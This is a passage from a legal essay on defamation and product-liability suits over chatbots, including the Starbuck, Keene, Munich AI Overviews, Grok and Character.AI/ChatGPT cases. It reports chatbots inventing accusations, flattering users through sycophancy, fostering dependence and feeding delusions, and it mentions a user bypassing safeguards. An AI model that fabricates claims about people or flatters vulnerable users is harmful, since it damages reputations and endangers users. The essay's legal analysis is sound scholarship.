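Starbuck's suit against Google lists 22 replies from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape, a criminal record and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck says he had complained publicly since December 2023, when he found that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him for two months, then wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. His lawyers sent letters to Google's legal department on July 31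 and August 12, 2025, and the first of the 22 replies dates from August 14.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She applied Delaware's pleading standard, which requires only that success be possible. She distinguished *Walters* because Judge Cason had ruled on evidence in that case, while the parties in *Starbuck* had not yet gathered any. Delaware law also does not require Starbuck to show that a reader believed the statements. Google assumed for its motion that a chatbot's reply can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

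Starbuck's boldest evidence of malice is the chatbot's own output. He alleges that Google's AI produced an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives dislike, and a count of 2,843,917 users who had received falsehoods about him. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the system's admissions but none of its other output, and says that he misused its tools to make them hallucinate. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, asks what happens when a chatbot allegedly "rats out" its maker.

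The confession is probably very weak evidence. A suggestive question about bias can make an admission the most likely reply, and predicting words does not give the model access to its designers' motives, or to a tally of other people's conversations unless Google has connected it to one. Google's internal records would be much better evidence on both points.

### State of mind, wording and notice

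Nobody at the company chose the sentence about the builder, so nobody there held a belief about it that the actual malice test could examine. Volokh argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that the knowledge that counts is the company's, not the AI's. A plaintiff must still show that the particular people responsible for the publication had that knowledge. At a newspaper those people are the reporter and the editor, but at a chatbot company they might be the engineers who tune the model, the staff who handle complaints or the lawyer who opens the letter. Google argued that notice to its legal department was not enough. Adams replied that running such a product is a team effort and that she could not yet exclude the lawyers, since there is hardly any case law on the question.

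The variety of replies also makes publication harder to prove. Courts presume that somebody read an article in a circulating newspaper, but a chatbot may produce a sentence only once, for one person. Two strangers approached Starbuck about things they had read in Google's AI, and his lawyer conceded that not knowing their names would probably become a problem. Adams inferred from the figure of 2.8 million that there were other readers, but warned that Starbuck might struggle to prove it later. The best evidence is the company's record of conversations, which a plaintiff can usually demand only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

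Companies may also learn of a falsehood only when they are sued, as OpenAI did with Walters. Nobody at the company could have known before then that one reply to one journalist was false. The plaintiffs who can show that a company knew earlier are those who complained to it early and repeatedly, so a case in Illinois may become important.

James Keene is suing Google for defamation over its AI Overviews. Keene went to prison for a drug conspiracy, helped the FBI gather evidence there against a suspected serial killer, and later wrote the memoir behind the television series *Black Bird*. In May and June 2025, AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. Keene says he complained three times and that Google apologised each time. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let most of his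 claim proceed. Keene's amended complaint of October 14 alleges that the life sentence reappeared in June 2026 and that a September Overview called him a former drug "kingpin" (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). He counts as a limited-purpose public figure, so the case could depend on whether Google knew of the errors and failed to act.

### How much a disclaimer should count

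Companies argue that disclaimers stop readers from taking a reply as fact and show that the company was not reckless.

A disclaimer cannot work as a contract against the builder, who never agreed to it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*, an excerpt from a longer article by Volokh, explains that users who waive their own rights cannot waive the rights of the person a reply defames. Volokh also argues that a statement can be defamatory even when its readers know there is a considerable risk of error. That seems to match how people behave, since a customer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the builder is a fraudster will probably call someone else.

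The *Walters* ruling gives warnings more weight, but besides a general disclaimer, Riehl had received replies telling him that the system could not do what he asked. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim to Go Forward* (2026), Durkin drew this distinction in Keene's case, contrasting someone who asks a chatbot to produce work and sees repeated signs of trouble with someone who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google. Google argued that readers could follow the link and find the mistake. Durkin thought the link made matters worse, because a citation suggests that the summary is faithful and that nobody needs to look further. Connor reports that a Munich court also rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly.

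Both American judges put off deciding how much weight to give Google's disclaimers, because the complaints did not mention them. Keene says his lawyer's test searches showed no disclaimers. Once there is evidence, a court should probably ask what the particular reader saw before the reply at issue. A notice under every answer does not help Martin identify which sentence to doubt. Such a notice may also count for less as the models improve. Reason's *Large Libel Models* quotes a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust them.

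On the question of recklessness, a general warning shows that the company knew its system makes mistakes, but not that it knew a particular statement was false. The warning seems unlikely to help a company that did nothing after receiving a letter about a specific accusation.

### Liability after notice, and negligent design

In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh proposes a route to liability for each standard of fault. For cases that require actual malice, he proposes liability after notice. A company can't know in advance that its model will invent a conviction for a particular person. But if that person reports the error and the company refuses to act, the company arguably knows it is spreading a falsehood. Companies would therefore need a "notice-and-blocking" system, loosely like the one in American copyright law, under which websites remove infringing material after a complaint. The proposal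 relies on existing libel doctrine, so it would not need a new statute. Bloomberg Government's contributors also expect courts to treat inaction after notice as evidence of reckless disregard.

A newspaper can delete a sentence, but a model can produce the same accusation in many wordings, so a filter that blocked only the exact text would miss most of them. A filter that blocked every reply linking Keene with drugs and prison would suppress the true story that he published himself. Companies might also block accurate statements to avoid trouble whenever a politician or a dishonest builder complains.

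*AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law*, from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, would limit the duty further. Its proposal would cover only concrete claims that the system made up, exclude users who asked for or supplied the accusation, and require the victim to identify the exact prompt and output. Excluding users who solicit falsehoods is sensible, and Google says Starbuck is one. But requiring the exact prompt would defeat many genuine victims' claims. Wolf River heard about the problem from customers who had cancelled, and the builder might never learn what Martin typed.

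Volokh's second route, for private plaintiffs, is negligent design, which he compares to a design defect claim. The main precaution he suggests, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, is checking that any quotation in a reply exists in the training data. The builder could similarly argue that the system should look for a supporting source before it attributes a conviction to a named person.

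This brings product law into a media tort. The court would examine how the system was planned and tested, as it would for a car, but the injury would still be to reputation, and the plaintiff would still have to prove fault. The First Amendment rules out strict liability, at least on matters of public concern. According to a comparison in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, the legal scholar Nina Brown goes further and develops a products-liability approach to chatbot defamation, while Jane Bambauer works on duties of care for AI speech that causes physical harm.

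*Walters* shows that a plaintiff claiming negligent design needs an expert who can name a workable precaution the company left out, not just evidence that the model hallucinates. That is expensive for a builder. Juries also have to decide a hard technical question, and the answer may be out of date by the trial, since a check that was impractical when the model came out could be routine two years later.

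### Objections to liability

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh concedes that liability could be costly and that allowing any such claims will bring many more, sound or not. In June 2026 he counted the eighth and ninth such suits in American courts, in which the plaintiffs complain that AI summaries overstated the allegations in published documents. Newspapers face similar suits, but a newspaper prints far fewer stories a day than a chatbot gives answers. Still, there have been few suits so far, and the fault standards remove weak claims, though slowly. John Goldberg, a Harvard tort scholar who reviewed the article for Jotwell, agrees that chatbot companies are more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms, but finds the prospects less grim than Volokh does.

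Media law also lets defendants in many states seek early dismissal of suits that target protected speech, under what are known as anti-SLAPP laws. The Daily Journal notes that neither OpenAI in *Walters* nor Google in the Wolf River case filed such a motion. One possible reason, as with Section 230, is that claiming the reply as their own speech would make it harder for the companies to deny authorship.

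In *The First Stab Theory*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh thinks the best argument for immunity is that a chatbot's answer is a useful starting point for research, and the law should not discourage companies from offering one just because it needs checking. The theory fits Riehl well, since he checked the claim with Gottlieb and dropped it. But Wolf River says its customers read about a lawsuit that never happened and cancelled their contracts.

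## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, two German publishers with a complaint much like Wolf River's won an order against Google from the Regional Court Munich I (LG München I, 2026). They had found the false text just over four months earlier. The judges treated the AI Overview as Google's own statement, much as they would treat a newspaper article.

### The searches and the complaints

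One plaintiff is a publishing house with twelve imprints that sells its titles through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam".

On 20 January 2026 that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for payment from customers who had already paid, frequent changes of name and unanswered phones. Six days later the same search produced another version, which said the shop billed people for "Premium Gold Packages" by citing phone calls that never happened. Both overviews linked the publishers to companies they had no connection to, and both cited a law firm's article that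 warned about somebody else and did not mention the publishers.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyer sent Google a letter and an email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyer submitted the complaint again. A search on 10 February still brought up a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

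Google argued that this change had removed the danger. The judges disagreed, because the system might generate the old claims again and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it did. Their injunction forbids Google from asserting or spreading eight listed claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary. The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach and order the detention of its managers if it does not pay. The injunction is not limited to Germany. The publishers had not requested damages, and the court awarded none.

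### Whose statement it was

Under the German Civil Code, people can demand that others stop violating their "personality right", which includes their reputation, and companies have a version of this right. A plaintiff who wants only an order to stop does not have to prove carelessness. Deciding whom to sue is harder. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German courts distinguish direct interferers, who commit the violation themselves, from indirect interferers, who only contribute to someone else's. Courts have treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, so these search engines need to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation.

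A company can also become a direct interferer by making other people's content its own. This happens when a reasonable average user would see the company as taking responsibility for that content. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has told judges to be cautious about reaching this conclusion. The issue is similar to the authorship dispute under Section 230.

The Munich judges started with the wording of the overviews. Search results consist of links and short extracts, whereas the overviews answered the query, sorted the accusations under headings about the alleged scam, and ended with advice to the reader. None of the linked pages had that structure. Google had introduced the system, and nobody else could influence its algorithms, so the judges held Google responsible for the overviews.

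The judges gave the most weight to the claims that appeared in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of frequently changing names. The judges added that if Google had merely displayed search results, the law firm's article would probably not have been the leading source, since it had nothing to do with the publishers.

Finally, the court reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have no remedy. They could not sue the law firm over an accusation it had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove.

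The missing remedy is a good reason to make Google act on complaints, but it does not show that Google made the statement. The invented connection is much stronger evidence of that, though it covers only hallucinations. The argument about wording applies most widely, because it also covers summaries of what other people wrote. Google had pointed to customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The judges replied that Google had made such complaints its own by reformulating them, and that reviews by unknown users did not prove them true. A company whose chatbot paraphrased a false forum post about Martin's builder could therefore be liable in Munich, while Section 230 might still protect an American company.

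### Precedents on search and autocomplete

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. In 2018 that court held that a search engine need not check pages before listing them. The court reasoned that a search engine's operator has no contact with the pages' authors and that the internet would be unusable without search engines, so a general duty to check would threaten a business that society wants.

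The Munich judges accepted this reasoning for links but not for overviews. Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone. Links already make the internet usable, so overviews are optional. Google's lawyers claimed at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave the court no evidence.

In the other decision, from 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible in principle for autocomplete suggestions, which its own software creates, but required it to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges distinguished these suggestions, which only help users form a question, from AI Overviews, which answer it.

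The judges considered whether a duty to check overviews should also begin only after a complaint, but left this open because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form. They refused, however, to limit the duty to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary that is critical of the ruling, suggests that this refusal could matter more to search companies than the question of authorship.

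Checking one disputed text against its sources is easy, but doing this for every overview in advance would be much harder because many correct answers would fail. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews written with Google's Gemini 3 model were correct. The linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers.

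### Readers who could have checked

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court responded by citing the "front-page reader" of German press law, who glances at a headline and does not open the newspaper. A publisher is responsible for a front-page statement that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. Courts apply the same rule to website teasers.

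The judges found that the overviews were complete statements with no hint of unreliability, so users had no particular reason to check them. They added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to open every link. Judge Durkin took a similar view of Google's links in Keene's case. The German doctrine helps plaintiffs a little more because it doesn't require an inquiry into what each reader believed.

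### The hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts, meaning companies that store information for their users, from liability for that information under certain conditions. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a host is usually liable only if it actually knows of a violation and then fails to remove or block the content. Like Section 230, the exemption covers only other people's information, but a company can lose it after learning of a violation.

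Google could not use the hosting exemption because the court had classified the overview as Google's own content. The exemption would not have blocked the injunction anyway, since Article 6(4) of the Act allows national courts to order even a genuine host to stop a violation. The classification would matter more in a suit for damages, where a host can rely on the exemption. In the Munich case, its main effect was that Google could not rely on the more lenient German rule for search engines.

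### Facts, opinions and two lost claims

German law treats factual claims and opinions differently. Someone who makes a damaging factual claim must show that it is true, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Google could not show this, and the publishers supported their denial of any link to the other companies with a sworn statement.

The publishers lost on two points. First, they had not shown that the alleged link to a debt-collection company was false, and the judges did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. Second, the publishers wanted a ban on the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a disreputable way, but neither overview contained it. Readers might have drawn that conclusion themselves, but the judges held that free speech prevented them from banning an opinion that readers infer from the text. Google had to pay 80% of the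 court costs and each publisher 10%.

The judges treated the overview's opening sentence, that the shop was known for dubious business practices, as an opinion because its factual and judgmental parts could not be separated. German constitutional law protects even unreasonable opinions. The judges banned this one mainly because it relied on the false link to the other companies. They also gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, because an algorithm had produced the opinion and it therefore did not express anybody's conviction, and because they regarded AI search as mainly commercial and at most secondarily a contribution to public debate.

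### Frankfurt, Hamburg and Berlin

German judges had already considered AI Overviews in 2025. A group of plastic surgeons went to the Frankfurt Regional Court over an overview about penis enlargement. According to the overview, surgeons sever the part of the penis hidden inside the body and move it outside. In the standard operation, they cut only the ligaments that hold it in place. The group feared that the description would scare patients away, and based its case on competition law, which forbids dominant companies to obstruct others unreasonably.

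The Frankfurt court rejected the application on 10 September 2025. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the judges found the text "ultimately not false" because the bullet points that followed explained the ligaments. They expected users to read the rest of the overview. The later Munich ruling is compatible with this, because the Munich judges said only that users could not be expected to open other pages. The Frankfurt judges also thought that an objectively wrong overview could break competition law, especially if it concerned health. PPC Land reports that they doubted Google could disclaim a text its own techniques had assembled, but heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that they left open whether the text was Google's own statement.

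Two weeks later, LG Hamburg (2025) ruled on a statement by xAI's chatbot Grok. In a public reply to a user on the social network X, Grok had listed German institutions that depended heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group that denies receiving any state money. The court banned the statement and held that it made no difference that AI had generated it. Grok described its own answers as based on facts, so the judges expected users to give them particular weight. xAI operated the Grok account and had made the statement its own by presenting it there.

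The Hamburg order directly supports holding a chatbot company responsible for false statements, but it is a weak precedent. Its reasoning is nine short paragraphs long, and xAI, which had to show that the claim was true, submitted nothing.

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) reached a different result in a trademark case. A perfume company objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode, a Google feature that lets users ask follow-up questions, because both named cheap imitations of its perfumes. The court held that Google did not control the content of the answers and provided only the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

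Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation. This concern is reasonable for faithful summaries. But the Berlin case is a weak argument against the Munich result because trademark liability depends on whether a company uses a sign in its own commercial communication, and because, according to SKW Schwarz, the perfume answers stayed largely within the content of the search results.

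Vetrugno sees these decisions, apart from Berlin's, as converging. He includes a ruling of 12 May 2026 by the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, which based a similar responsibility on unfair-competition law. This reading is a bit too confident, because the surgeons lost in Frankfurt and xAI did not defend itself in Hamburg.

Google called the Munich errors "specific and narrow" and said it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). There appears to have been no appeal decision as of early December 2026. Because the injunction is interim relief, appeals against it can go no further than the higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice may therefore first address the question in the Hamm case, where the judges allowed an appeal.

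### A private chat without web pages

If Martin's chatbot had written the accusation against the builder from its trained model alone, without web retrieval or links, most of the Munich reasoning would apply more easily. The reply could hardly be mistaken for a list of search results, and the builder could sue only the company. The Berlin reasoning would help the company less because the reply would not be summarising third-party pages.

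The practical argument would be weaker for a model that answers from training. The Munich judges relied on Google's ability to compare the overview with its sources, and such a model provides no list of pages to check. The company would have to look for independent evidence of a conviction. German law still places the burden of proof on the company, so if it found no evidence, it would have to stop the claim from appearing and would face the same filtering difficulties as American companies.

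Many chatbots also display a notice that they make mistakes, whereas the Munich judges noted that the overviews gave no hint of this. A chatbot company could cite this difference in its defense, but a general notice would probably not be enough, because the judges also held that a speaker remains liable even if further research would expose the error.

The builder's biggest obstacle is finding out what the chatbot said. The Munich publishers could repeat the search, and Google suggested the search terms. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* reports that Campact learned of Grok's claim because the conversation was public on X. A statement to one listener can be enough for a claim under German law, but Martin's conversation is private, so the builder would need Martin to show it to him.

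The Munich court noted that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally takes precedence over national law, and that the only reason it did not apply was that the plaintiffs were companies. The builder is a natural person, so a court might first have to consider his rights over his personal data under the regulation.

### Press law with a commercial speaker

The German approach works well for false statements about third parties. The publishers did not have to identify an employee who knew about the error or a customer who had left because of it, and they could get a court order while the harm was still recent. Damages are harder to get because German law normally requires fault, so it matters again who at the company was careless.

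The doctrine offers little protection against the other harms. The overviews told readers what to do about the supposed scam, but the court used this advice only as evidence that the text was Google's own. A reader who followed the advice and refused to pay a legitimate bill would need another legal basis to sue Google. Martin would also need one to sue over the ibuprofen answer or the months of harmful conversation. A slanted but accurate answer about hospitals does not violate anyone's personality right.

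The court's view of machine-made opinions could affect political answers. It held Google as responsible as a newspaper but gave it less constitutional protection. If other courts follow, chatbot companies may find it harder than newspapers to resist rules on how they present elections. However, the judges weighed only Google's interests against the publishers', and a case about political answers would also have to consider what users are entitled to read.

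The judges also called Google a "provider", citing the definition in the EU's AI Act, a product-safety law. The term added little, because they had already held that the Act gave the publishers no claim in court. Their argument about control is a more important similarity to product law. They held Google responsible for the overview because it introduced and controls the system, even though no employee approved the sentence. This reasoning fits less well when a small firm rents a model whose algorithms it cannot change, but the Hamburg court's reasoning could still apply because the firm presents the replies under its own name.

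## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the ChatGPT injury suits

The Munich publishers won because the judges treated machine-generated text as Google's own words. Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, instead argued that the app was a defective product. A federal judge in Florida allowed that claim to proceed in May 2025, and injured users and bereaved families have since brought dozens of similar suits against OpenAI.

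### The app and the claims

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google, which refused to release their earlier chatbot model on safety and fairness grounds. *Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, recounts Garcia's allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to accept as true at that stage.

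Sewell Setzer was 14 when he downloaded the app, then rated for ages 12 and over, in April 2023. He became attached to characters modelled on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. He also talked to a character that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Over the following months he became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and did worse at school. A human therapist, who didn't know about the app, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with one of the characters.

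Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. She claimed they had supplied a defective product, failed to warn of its dangers, acted negligently and deceived consumers. Conway dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact.

The negligence claim was difficult because the law rarely makes one person responsible for another's suicide, as Tone illustrates with the flooded trench. Florida makes an exception for hospitals and others who have custody of the person, but Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had custody of her son. Conway relied on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of harm, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that Google employees warned, before Character Technologies existed, that users might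 read too much meaning into a model's text.

Conway also kept Google in the case as a possible component maker. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model and supplied computing services tailored to the app. Conway stressed the close relationship between the two companies, and wrote that Google would not count as a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. Goldman therefore reads too much into the ruling when he worries, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that any developer who licenses a model could become strictly liable for whatever other firms build with it. A developer that rents the same model to thousands of small firms would have a better defence than Google.

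### The line between design and content

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that product law does not cover ideas. Conway accepted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and that they disagree about social media platforms. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed Lyft's app for distracting the driver. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product for that claim, because the alleged defect was in the app and not in any idea it expressed.

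Garcia objected to the content of the sexual conversations and of the characters' remarks about suicide. She also objected to the app's design, because it did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She therefore held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

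American courts developed the line between ideas and products in cases about books, charts and games. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the mushroom foragers lost because the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. They had cited earlier cases about Jeppesen, a publisher of charts for pilots, that were difficult to reconcile with that view. An airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas in 1964, and the insurer blamed Jeppesen's chart. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the chart was defective because two drawings on it looked as if they shared a scale but did not, even though its words and figures were correct. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court upheld Jeppesen's liability for a chart that accurately reproduced a faulty government landing procedure.

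The *Winter* judges compared a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also count as a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed to produce. That remark could help Martin, because asking whether two drugs are safe together is more like consulting a chart than weighing an author's opinion. The comparison is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot than for a program that only checks drug interactions, because nobody built the chatbot to produce that particular result.

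In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), which Conway cited, the parents of three students killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued the makers of video games, a film and websites that they said had influenced the 14-year-old shooter. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati said that the cassettes and cartridges could be products but the ideas they conveyed could not.

The plaintiffs' best counterexample is *Lemmon v. Snap*, the case about Snapchat's speed display. The parents claimed that the feature itself, rather than any message, encouraged their sons to speed, and the Ninth Circuit held that Snap could have met its duty without editing anyone's posts. But the court decided only whether Section 230 blocked the claim. It did not hold that Snapchat was a product, and a speed display is much easier to separate from words than a chatbot's manner of speaking.

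### Whether the output is speech

The company mainly argued that damages would restrict speech its users have a right to receive. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a George Mason University slide deck, reproduces the company's comparison with failed suits over music, films, television and video games. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men when Oklahoma barred sales to them.

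The company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court protected video games in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway thought the company had listed similarities between its characters and those in video games without explaining why they mattered. She took more guidance from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social networks moderate posts. Barrett had asked whether a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content has made an expressive choice of its own. Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. She did not rule that it was unprotected, and she left room for the company to try again once both sides had gathered evidence.

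Critics quickly attacked this part of the order. In *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Clay Calvert argues that *Brown* settles the matter because chatbots also use characters and dialogue. He notes that Barrett was discussing software that sorts other people's posts, whereas Character.AI writes new text. He also finds it odd to ask about a human editor's choices when the rights at stake belong to the users.

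In a brief supporting the company's request for an immediate appeal, FIRE (2025) argued more broadly that developers express themselves by selecting training text and tuning the model, and that users add their own expression through their prompts. It argued that if output were not speech, a government could forbid AI systems to criticise officials. It also argued that output that was not speech could not defame anyone, although courts were already hearing defamation suits over chatbots.

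Goldman thinks words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only real question is who is speaking. He suspects the defendants relied on listeners' rights to avoid answering that question, so that they could still deny being publishers in a defamation suit.

Garcia's lawyers answer that expression requires human intention. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents her, says the order found that the outputs lack this intention and so are not protected, but that overstates what Conway decided. The critics have the better argument about intention, because a reader can learn something from a text that nobody intended. Garcia could still win if the output is speech, since courts award damages for fraud and defamation, which are speech too. A more convincing reply is that a duty to check users' ages, or to notice when a child is in danger, doesn't punish anyone for expressing an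 idea, though this works only if courts can separate the chatbot's design from its words.

No higher court reviewed the order. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. The order is therefore a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and other courts can disagree with it.

### Five alleged defects

One way to apply Conway's line is to ask what the company would have to change. The table does this for five complaints that recur in the chatbot suits.

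| Alleged defect | What the company would change | Design or content |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | The sign-up process | Design |
| Human-like persona | Interface features, instructions and training | Mostly design |
| Flattery | The rewards used in training | Disputed |
| Weak crisis response | Software that detects danger and responds to it | Design, except for the wording of the reply |
| A harmful sentence | The sentence | Content |

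The age check is the clearest case because a court can assess it without reading any conversations. Goldman objects that the First Amendment categorically bars the government from requiring age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one. A month after he wrote this, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. That decision covers only sexual material that the law may keep from children, so his objection still has some force for an ordinary chatbot.

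Some features of a chatbot's persona belong to its interface. Character.AI displayed moving dots, as if a person were typing, and the company could remove them without changing any reply. Its characters also stuttered and, according to Garcia, often insisted that they were real people, but these habits exist only in the words of the replies. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that, in one of the suits against OpenAI, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after his 15-year-old son mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. If so, nobody at OpenAI designed that persona, and it developed from one reply to the next.

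Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is even harder to classify. It resembles a design defect because it comes from training and is present in every unit. Human reviewers tend to prefer agreeable replies, and developers reward the model for producing them. But people can observe flattery only by reading what the chatbot writes, and developers can fix it only by making the chatbot write something else. The reply that described Martin's hopelessness as reasonable was both a product of this training and an opinion about his life.

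In a crisis, the company can detect danger, interrupt the conversation or alert somebody without taking a position on any idea, but the text that appears next is content. A single harmful sentence is the easiest to classify as content, and *Winter* and *James* would normally protect it. But if the company's own tests showed that the model wrote such sentences in a predictable share of long conversations, a plaintiff could call the same sentence a sign of a flawed design.

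Goldman concludes that the line is "illusory". He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that design choices are themselves expression. FIRE quotes a federal judge in Illinois who dismissed claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The judge compared the plaintiffs' theory to banning authors from ending chapters on cliffhangers.

The objection is strong for chatbots, whose function is to produce words. It does not defeat the claims about age checks and crisis detection, and it goes too far if it means that no design choice in a chatbot can be careless. A workable compromise would treat a flaw as a design flaw when it appears as a measurable pattern across many conversations, regardless of subject, and the company could have found it before release. Flattery would often meet that test, but a single bad remark would not. Courts would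 still have to keep plaintiffs from using the word "pattern" to attack a viewpoint they disliked.

### The families' suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, claiming that the company had designed ChatGPT to foster dependence and that its systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but no one had intervened. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and had bypassed its safeguards. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years. These are typical defenses in product cases, where the maker blames misuse and other causes. OpenAI also invokes Section 230.

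Raine's case is now part of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431), which a single San Francisco judge manages until trial. The cases share the allegation that OpenAI's GPT-4o is a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The original request to coordinate them covered eight cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Five were about the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involved minors. In four of them, the families also relied on California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, arguing that breaking it is negligence in itself. That argument would require proof of something close to intent, which is difficult when nobody at the company read the messages.

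Focal News reports that 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by December 2026. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, and strict liability applies only to products.

A California state court ruling gives OpenAI some support. In *Social Media Cases*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court held in October 2023 that social media platforms were not products under product liability law. But she let the plaintiffs sue for negligence and rejected the platforms' defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment. If Schulman took the same view of ChatGPT, the families would lose their strict liability claims and would have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. He does not appear to have ruled on this as of early December 2026.

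Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck v. Meta*, to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state one, and he refused on April 13, 2026. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that killed Adams is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product or whether it caused either death.

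Adams's case is a useful test of what product law adds. She was not a party to the conversations, and ChatGPT did not publish anything that damaged her reputation. Strict liability can cover bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with bad brakes, so her estate does not have to show that she used or bought ChatGPT.

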